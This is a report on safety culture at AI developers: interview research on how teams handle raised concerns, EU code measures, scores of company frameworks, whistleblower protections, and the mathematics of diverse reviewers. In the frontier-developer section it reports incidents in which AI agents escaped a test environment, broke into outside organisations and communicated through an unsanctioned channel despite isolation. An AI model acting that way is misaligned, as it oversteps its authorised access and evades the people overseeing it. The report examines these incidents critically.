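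The risk can also drive away the people best placed to notice a problem. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to "pull the plug" on a product. He had no protection if he did so, and he thought people in his position were often too junior for such decisions. Other interviewees thought the risk was greater for staff from marginalised groups, and several cited the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence.

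At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early results, several groups proposed letting people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, veto an AI system without being overruled. This would give a junior tester causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' sense. However, it would also let one mistaken objection block a useful product, and the workshop did not test how often that would happen. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a more modest process that their companies already used. Every new product went through an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment classed as sensitive. Most of those who had experienced this process liked it.

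### Whose expertise counts

Safety staff can only assess what other people show them. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers might not share all the details of a system with a safety team they considered not "technical enough". Another participant said a designer on the team was usually left out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Both accounts come from a study of eight people, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. But it could sustain itself, because a reviewer who has seen only part of a system will miss faults or ask questions with obvious answers, which would seem to confirm that the reviewer wasn't technical enough.

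The engineers' doubts may sometimes be justified. Martelaro and colleagues note that people doing hazard analysis may not understand how an algorithm works and may struggle to trace the source of a problem. But the sensible response is to give them more information or pair them with an engineer. A designer who knows how customers use a product may also foresee a failure that no engineer has thought of. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly include such people in fairness testing, for instance by having user researchers bring in customers' evidence of harm.

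Competition inside a team may also discourage people from sharing information, because an engineer who expects colleagues to exploit a mistake has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw in their own model. The non-profit Partnership on AI interviewed people about why women and members of minorities leave AI teams. One described a former team as "a war zone" in which colleagues tore each other down and stole credit. Another knew of several people who had taken medical leave because of stress, on a team building a conversational agent under pressure from rival products. The interviews were about why people leave, so they do not show that these teams missed more faults.

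Participants also left because of prejudice or a lack of opportunities to develop. Women in technical jobs said colleagues questioned their expertise, and people in other roles were told they were "just the program manager". One participant left largely because colleagues insisted on a single, fixed role, which ruled out working across disciplines. When such people leave, a team may lose its knowledge of past failures and the contacts needed to get new ones fixed. Participants who wanted to stay often credited their manager, for example one who named each contributor in presentations or noticed when someone had been talked over.

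### What interviews leave unknown

Almost everything known about these conditions comes from what people say about them. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. The interviews provide good evidence that launch deadlines can keep teams from acting on a valid concern, because several groups of researchers heard similar accounts from people in different jobs. But interviews can't show how much difference a deadline makes, because that would require a comparison with similar teams that had more time, which few studies include.

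The people who agree to an interview may also differ from their colleagues. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to get eight. Widder and colleagues looked for engineers who had had ethical concerns, and they warn that their results don't show how common any concern is. Interviews could therefore overstate or understate the problems, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk but those with the most serious stories may be least free to do so.

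Most research has concentrated on people who already champion responsible AI. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studies other employees, and notes that methods for supporting champions may not work for people who have no particular wish to lead such efforts. Ali and colleagues provide limited evidence about this larger group. They contacted ten product managers at big technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

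Interviews also tend to give one side of a dispute. A manager who overruled an objection may have known that another team had already dealt with the problem, or may have judged correctly that it was minor. Researchers rarely have the test results that would show who was right. They rarely count the failures that a team prevented, which is difficult because a cancelled product harms nobody. Deng and colleagues describe one of the better attempts to measure change, in which researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners felt that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but their impressions don't show whether it released fewer faulty systems.

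### One fault, from discovery to launch

An organisation can examine its own arrangements without waiting for better studies. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt a hazard analysis method that engineers use for complex systems such as nuclear power plants. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back, then looks for ways a wrong, late or missing action could cause harm. Rismani and colleagues applied the method to three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and argue that it helps trace each harm to the people who could prevent it.

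The same approach can apply to a launch decision. Suppose a bank plans to start using an AI model for loan applications in two weeks. A tester finds that it wrongly rejects reliable borrowers over 60 twice as often as younger ones. The table shows a plausible division of power in such a bank.

| Person | What they know about the fault | What they can do | Can they stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
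| Tester | All the test results | Report it | No |
| Engineer | The results and perhaps the cause | Repair the model, if given time | Only by refusing to finish the work |
| Responsible-AI adviser | What the tester passes on | Recommend a delay | Only if the bank has granted a veto |
| Product manager | A summary | Provide time for repairs or ask for a new date | For a few days, at the expense of their own targets |
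| Executive in charge | What the product manager reports | Postpone, restrict or cancel the launch | Yes |

The tester knows most about the fault but has no power over the launch, and the executive who has that power may know very little about it. The finding can also become vaguer each time someone passes it on. "Twice as many wrongful rejections" may reach the executive as "some fairness questions outstanding", which sounds as if it can wait. If none of the five acts, the launch goes ahead as planned.

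The bank could change this by requiring the executive to sign a list of unresolved faults, in the testers' own words, before any launch. An unanswered finding would then delay the launch without the tester having to persuade three people first. The executive could still accept the risk, but could not later claim to have been unaware of it. The executive might also find a better option than launching or cancelling, such as using the model for younger applicants while staff still assess the over-60s until the engineers fix it.

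## Safety culture at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers face the bank's problem on a larger scale, because a fault that a tester can't get fixed may reach millions of users. Several of these companies have promised in writing to let staff report concerns about risk, and a European code now describes a healthy culture. Events since 2024 give some evidence of whether the companies have kept their promises.

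### What the EU code asks of developers

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers responsibilities, resources and culture. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risks among people with different interests. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates and for managing the response to serious incidents. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well they manage those risks and incidents, and must not run research or product development. A board committee or other independent body oversees the whole process, and an internal auditor tells that body whether the process is adequate. A developer that does all of this counts as complying with the measure, but it may choose another arrangement, and smaller companies can use a simpler one.

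This separation gives the job of reporting bad news to at least one senior person who has no product of their own to protect. But it does not give that person a veto over a release, so they could end up like the ethics staff who told Ali and colleagues that they could recommend changes but not require them.

Under Measure 8.2, a developer's management must monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the colleagues who train the next model, so a company can weaken its safety work by giving its safety researchers less computing power, even if it cuts no jobs.

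Measure 8.3 requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced" approach to them. The chapter gives seven example indicators of such a culture. The right-hand column of the table lists what a regulator could ask for, and is not part of the code.

| Indicator in the code | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework clearly | Whether staff can describe what the framework requires |
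| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Records of challenges and the decisions that followed |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Bonus rules and reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Results and response rates for each team |
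| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | A sample of reports, followed from start to finish |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the annual notice |
| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe are real | Later appraisals, pay and dismissals of those who spoke up |

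These are only examples, so a developer can comply without meeting any particular one. Some are also better evidence of safety culture than others. A company can meet the sixth by sending one email a year, whereas the fifth depends on how managers respond to reports. Even for the fifth, heavy use of a reporting channel is as hard to interpret as Edmondson's hospital error counts.

The last indicator protects anyone "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities", so it is unclear whether it covers an employee who goes to the press.

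The chapter also applies the idea of a just culture to whole companies. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and later explain the breach's root causes. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to report, although a company that expects a lawsuit may still have reason to say as little as possible.

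### Who has signed and how enforcement has gone

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in another way. The safety chapter, which contains the duty to promote a risk culture, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that just 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. Many signatories therefore do not have this duty.

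The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

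The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

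Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over a stage of development in which safety staff do much of their work. The code calls for its signatories to manage risks during development too, but it is voluntary.

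In November, the Commission asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and Bloomberg had reported that formal probes could open that month.

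Most of the questions officials have publicly described concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The question about changed practices comes closest to culture. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) likewise sets out how developers must give evaluators technical access to a model, but a regulator cannot learn from a model whether its testers are afraid of their manager. Developers therefore have little guidance so far on what the Commission would accept as a healthy risk culture, or what it would do if a developer lacked one.

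### What twelve companies put in writing

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three criteria concern culture. Frameworks earn credit for "tone from the top" when their language shows a strong commitment to managing risk. They earn credit for "risk culture" through a commitment to build such a culture, or through components such as training and safety drills. Credit for "speak-up culture" is based on clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to keep staff speaking up.

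The table gives each company's three scores from the paper's appendix, ordered by their average, and adds whether the company has signed the EU's safety chapter.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average | Signed the EU chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | Yes |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | Yes |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | No |
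| Nvidia | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | No |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | Yes |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | Yes |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | No |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | No |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | Yes |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | No |

The companies' scores differ most on speaking up. Four score at least 75 per cent, while seven score 10 per cent or less (the figure is seven in the paper's appendix but eight in its text). Anthropic's framework promised an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that executive. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework mentioned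 a whistleblower policy but did not promise to refrain from retaliation.

These scores assess documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal practices than one with many. The tone criterion is the easiest to satisfy with words alone. xAI scored 50 per cent on it partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also scored 50 per cent for risk culture, based on a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Nvidia's 75 per cent is better supported, since its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, but the score doesn't show whether the drills take place.

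The scores can also leave out promises a company makes outside its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, noted in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only company assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A low score for OpenAI's framework therefore doesn't mean that its employees had no written protection.

Culture hardly affects the overall ranking. It makes up 10 per cent of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so a perfect culture score adds only 2.5 percentage points. These three criteria are therefore a much better guide to a company's culture than its overall score.

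Judging by the same frameworks, few companies had the separation of roles in Measure 8.1 when Stelling and colleagues assessed them. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a risk officer in any detail, and it was unclear whether that person made decisions about risk or checked other people's decisions. OpenAI scored well for an internal safety group that advises its leaders, but the leaders can also make decisions without the group. Companies may have created some of these roles without mentioning them in a framework, but if they had not, most signatories had a good deal to change.

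### Promises and events

OpenAI faced a public dispute about its safety culture in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned. He had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on social media that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The team's other leader, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and the company dissolved the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

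A few days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements prohibited departing staff from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company then released most former employees from the terms. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, people with much of their wealth in its shares had a strong reason to keep quiet. Outsiders would have heard less criticism than staff had, and could have assumed that staff were content.

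In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to drop agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks, set up anonymous reporting and accept open criticism. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now includes non-retaliation and working reporting channels among its indicators of a healthy risk culture.

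Departures are weak evidence about how many failures a company catches. People who leave in protest know the company well, but they have seen only part of it and may have been wrong in the dispute that made them leave. Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful than his general verdict, because a company could settle it by publishing how much computing power its safety teams requested and received. Measure 8.2 would let a regulator ask for that information.

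Reorganisations are hard to interpret. When OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team in February 2026, TechCrunch reported that the company called this a routine reorganisation and moved the members to other teams. Spreading safety specialists around a company can bring them closer to the products, but it can also break up the working relationships that Ali and colleagues found ethics staff depend on to persuade others.

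Some companies changed their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to letting outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Under its revised framework, Google DeepMind could justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change, though they accept that a company may strengthen its practices while simplifying its documents. Comparing risk with competitors could spread the normalisation of deviance across an industry, with each company accepting slightly more risk than the last.

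In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more important promise from the third version of its policy, which was to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it published extensive reasons, but critics were not satisfied. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, cited the decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

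That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A score based on Anthropic's framework would have fallen when the company gave up its earlier promise to pause, but this voluntary delay would not have changed it.

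### The July 2026 break-in

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented failure at a frontier developer, but more is known about the agents involved than about OpenAI itself. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. This finding does not show whether anyone at OpenAI had doubted the isolation beforehand, or how the company handled any warning.

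California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, concerns OpenAI's responsibility more directly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is one side's claim, and the case has only just begun. If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages, they could show whether staff foresaw the danger, whom they told and how managers replied.

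OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Axios reported that the company announced a two-week pause of some training on 18 August. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

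These measures are mainly technical. The organisational remedies require staff to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and require a review before the model moves from research to use by staff and again before its release. These requirements create the kind of checkpoint that Madaio and colleagues' participants lacked. How much they help will depend on whether reviewers have enough time and can refuse approval.

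The pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its framework, because they delayed work the company wanted to do. But they followed visible incidents, when the pressure to act was greatest. A harder test of culture is whether a company will stop when a single tester has found something worrying and nobody outside knows about it.

### Protection for staff who report risks

Employees whose concerns are not heard inside the company may turn to a regulator. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The experts who led the code's drafting considered existing protections too limited and recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel at the AI Office, which has since launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes.

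California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An agreement that prevented such a report would be unlawful.

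The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, unless the report accuses one of them. The updates give employees a reason to keep reporting, and the quarterly sharing makes it harder for a warning to get lost before it reaches the company's leaders.

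The law's protection is narrow in other ways. It covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product designer who discovers a hazard may not qualify. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who found that a model treated job applicants unfairly would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

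Senate Bill 53 also makes companies' own promises partly enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The penalty makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to replace "will" with "may".

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to the authorities or to their employer. It would cover far more employees than California's law, including those at companies that only use AI.

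### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, calls for new internal safety teams and outside checks. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form the teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

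The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the EU code. It could also change more at some companies than at others. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on involving external auditors, giving 75 per cent to Anthropic, 50 per cent to OpenAI, 10 per cent each to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and zero to Nvidia.

The deadlines are awkward because companies must choose auditors a month before the standards are due. The scope of the audit also matters. Anthropic's framework limited its yearly outside review to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. An auditor with the same instructions could confirm that a company has a reporting channel without learning that staff are afraid to use it. Auditors would learn more by interviewing staff in private and tracing a few reports from the first message to the final decision.

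### Whether better scores go with fewer failures

Staff surveys could provide some of the missing evidence on safety culture, but companies tend to publish results on other subjects. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), for example, reports that 91 per cent of responding employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This may help explain how urgent they consider their work, but it doesn't show whether they would tell a manager that a model wasn't ready.

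Even a good survey of safety culture leaves out people who have resigned. Suppose 70 of 100 employees feel able to raise concerns. If 20 of the other 30 leave, the score in the next survey will rise from 70 to 88 per cent (70 of 80), although the remaining employees feel no more able to speak up and the company has lost 20 people who might have noticed problems. A company should therefore publish the number of departures alongside its survey results and ask those who leave the same questions.

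Nobody appears to have shown that better scores on any published measure of culture at frontier developers predict fewer failures. Stelling and colleagues did not compare their scores with incidents, and suggest that later work could examine whether stronger commitments go with better practice. The events of 2026 are hard to interpret. Anthropic had the highest culture score of the 12 companies and OpenAI a much lower one, yet models from both broke into outside organisations. Both companies build unusually capable agents and test them extensively, so this kind of failure had more opportunities to occur there than at a company such as Cohere. They may also be more likely to discover and disclose such failures.

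Comparing companies will not soon show whether safety culture is related to incidents. With 12 companies, a correlation between the two would need to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, but Clarke's review of industrial studies found a correlation of only 0.33 between safety climate and later injuries. A study would need about 70 organisations or teams to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and there are far fewer than 70 frontier developers.

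A large developer could study how psychological safety affects oversight by comparing its own teams, because psychological safety varies so much within organisations. It could measure each team's psychological safety with an anonymous survey, then plant known faults in the models and test results that the teams review over the following year. It would record what share of the faults each team noticed, what share it reported and how long managers took to respond. If teams that felt safer reported a larger share of the faults they noticed but did not notice more faults, the company would know that it had improved its culture but still had to improve its testing.

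## When a varied team should catch more failures

Even if the members of a team report everything they notice, the team will still miss the failures that none of them notices. How much another reviewer helps depends on which failures that person misses. Two people who each spot 40 of 50 faults may together find anywhere from 40 to all 50. If their misses are independent, they will find 48 on average, because each misses a fifth of the faults and the chance that both miss any given fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

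### What extra reviewers add if their misses are independent

When reviewers miss failures independently, the chance that all of them miss a particular one is the product of their miss rates. If each of n reviewers has a probability p of finding a failure, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Out of N failures, the team can therefore expect to find

found(n) = N(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to 11 studies of computer interfaces. In some, researchers watched people use an interface, and in others, evaluators inspected it for problems. The curve fitted well, with an average p of 0.31. At that rate, one reviewer finds 31 per cent of the problems, two find 52 per cent, five find 84 per cent and ten find 98 per cent. Each reviewer finds fewer new problems than the one before, because more of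 the problems have already been found.

The studies also show how much skill matters. Three groups inspected the same automated voice system for transferring money between bank accounts. On average, a non-specialist found 22 per cent of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41 per cent, and a usability specialist who also knew this kind of interface found 60 per cent. If non-specialists missed problems independently of one another, it would take four of them to match one person with both kinds of expertise.

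The curve probably overestimates how many of the problems a large team will find. It uses one average p for every problem, although some are much easier to find than others, and Nielsen and Landauer acknowledge that it leaves out a likely correlation between what different people find. Such studies also can't count problems that nobody found. An organisation that judges its reviewers by the failures they have collectively caught likewise leaves out the failures they all missed.

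### Why similar reviewers miss the same failures

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s because some safety systems relied on it. In *N-version programming*, several people each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input, just as a second reviewer is most useful if they catch most of what the first one missed.

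Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

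About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles as if that were the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

The programmers were a fairly varied group. Their earlier degrees included biology, physics and management science, and their work experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Yet the shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

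These were short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so the tenfold excess of joint failures may not apply elsewhere. The experiment is still strong evidence that people who work separately and have different backgrounds can make the same mistakes. But extra versions can be useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that combining three programs by voting was on average about ten times as reliable as using a single program, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

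The question has become topical again because AI can write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. A company that tries it should measure how often its versions fail together, particularly if the same model wrote them all.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate work does not produce independent failures. Their argument applies equally to reviewers. Let m be the probability that a reviewer of a certain type misses a particular failure, so that m is high for obscure failures and low for obvious ones. Two reviewers of this type who work separately both miss that failure with probability m². Averaging over all failures, written E, gives

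P(both miss) = E[m²] = E[m]² + Var(m)

The first term, E[m]², is what independence would predict from the average miss rate. The second is the variance of m, which measures how much failures differ in difficulty. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every failure is equally hard to spot. In practice failures differ, so two similar reviewers will miss more of them together than independence predicts, even if they never speak to each other. If the first reviewer has missed something, it is probably one of the harder failures, so the second will probably miss it too. These *correlated misses* reduce what the second reviewer adds.

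### Pairing reviewers of different kinds

What one person finds difficult may be easy for someone with other training. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. If reviewers of types A and B miss a particular failure with probabilities mA and mB, then

P(both miss) = E[mA] × E[mB] + Cov(mA, mB)

The covariance is positive if the two types tend to struggle with the same failures, and negative if the failures that are hard for one type tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair catches more failures than it would if the two types missed failures independently.

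Suppose that half of a hiring system's failures are technical, such as mistranscribed answers, and half concern employment practice, such as giving weight to something irrelevant to the job. Engineers (type A) miss 20 per cent of the technical failures and 80 per cent of the employment ones. For recruiters (type B), these rates are reversed. An engineer or a recruiter working alone misses half of all failures.

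| Pair | Technical failures both miss | Employment failures both miss | All failures both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 34% |
| Two recruiters | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 34% |
| An engineer and a recruiter | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 16% |
| Prediction from independence | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The formulas give the same results. An engineer's miss rate is always 0.3 above or below the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the chance that two engineers both miss a failure is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. For the mixed pair, the covariance is −0.09, so the chance is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

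The gap matters in larger teams too. Nielsen and Landauer's curve predicts that five people who each find half of the failures will together find 97 per cent. Five engineers would find only 84 per cent, because all five often miss the same employment failures. Three engineers and two recruiters would find 99 per cent.

Real reviewers are unlikely to complement each other this neatly. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. But mixing can help even when the correlation is positive. Because the average of (mA − mB)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. So a manager who doesn't know which type is better does at least as well, on average, by hiring one of each as by picking one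 type at random and hiring two.

### When a similar reviewer is the better choice

The two engineers in the example miss only 4 per cent of technical failures, compared with 16 per cent for the mixed pair. If technical failures made up more than 80 per cent of all failures, two engineers would catch more overall. The recruiter helps only because the system often fails in ways that recruiters notice. By the same reasoning, a second engineer of a different age or nationality catches no additional failures if that person misses the same ones as the first. Background can affect what people notice, but an employer has to check whether it does for the failures in question.

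The new reviewer also has to be competent. Suppose the engineer's partner is a trainee recruiter who misses 95 per cent of technical failures and 70 per cent of employment ones. This pair misses 19 per cent of the technical failures (0.2 × 0.95) and 56 per cent of the employment ones (0.8 × 0.7), or 37.5 per cent overall. That is worse than the 34 per cent for two engineers, even though the trainee's strengths differ from the engineer's and the covariance is negative. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same danger in software, where a second method can be very different from the first but so unreliable that using the first method twice is safer. They add that two methods that are each worse on average than a third may differ so much that together they beat using the third method twice.

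A low correlation is therefore not enough reason to choose a reviewer. A better measure is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches. A second engineer would catch 32 per cent of what the first engineer missed, the trainee 25 per cent and the experienced recruiter 68 per cent. An employer could estimate these figures by planting the same faults in the work that several people review and recording who missed which. Without such a test, the employer would have to guess, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that developers seldom know their methods' strengths and weaknesses well enough to choose the best combination.

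All these figures assume that a failure counts as caught if either reviewer notices it. But a reviewer who is alone in noticing something may not persuade anyone. This matters more for mixed pairs, because their members more often notice different things. In the example, both engineers notice the same failure 34 per cent of the time, and only one notices it 32 per cent of the time. For the engineer and the recruiter, the figures are 16 and 68 per cent. If the organisation acts on every failure that both notice but only on a share s of those that one person notices, it acts on

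0.34 + 0.32s for the two engineers, and
0.16 + 0.68s for the engineer and the recruiter.

The two are equal when s is 0.5. If colleagues dismiss more than half of the valid concerns that only one person has noticed, the mixed pair achieves less than the two engineers, despite noticing far more. The way a group discusses its findings can therefore cancel the benefit of varied members.

A majority vote can do even more damage. Suppose three specialists each see every failure in their own field and none in the other two fields. The team catches every failure if any one of them can raise the alarm, but none if two must agree, because the two who miss a failure always outvote the one who sees it. Under that rule, three specialists from the same field would at least catch the failures in that field. Littlewood and colleagues note that diversity is not necessarily an advantage in systems where two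 out of three must agree.

Letting any reviewer raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. Two reviewers who each wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound outputs will together flag 19 per cent if their mistakes are independent, and 20 per cent if they never flag the same output. A mixed pair may well come close to 20 per cent, since people who notice different failures may also be suspicious of different harmless things. An organisation that compares teams should therefore measure their false-alarm rates as well as their hit rates. A sensible compromise may be to let anyone send an output for a closer look, but to require stronger evidence before stopping the system.

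### Hong and Page's claim that diversity trumps ability

A better-known and more ambitious argument for varied teams is that a diverse group can beat a group of the most able individuals. Hong and Page (2004) based this argument on a computer simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

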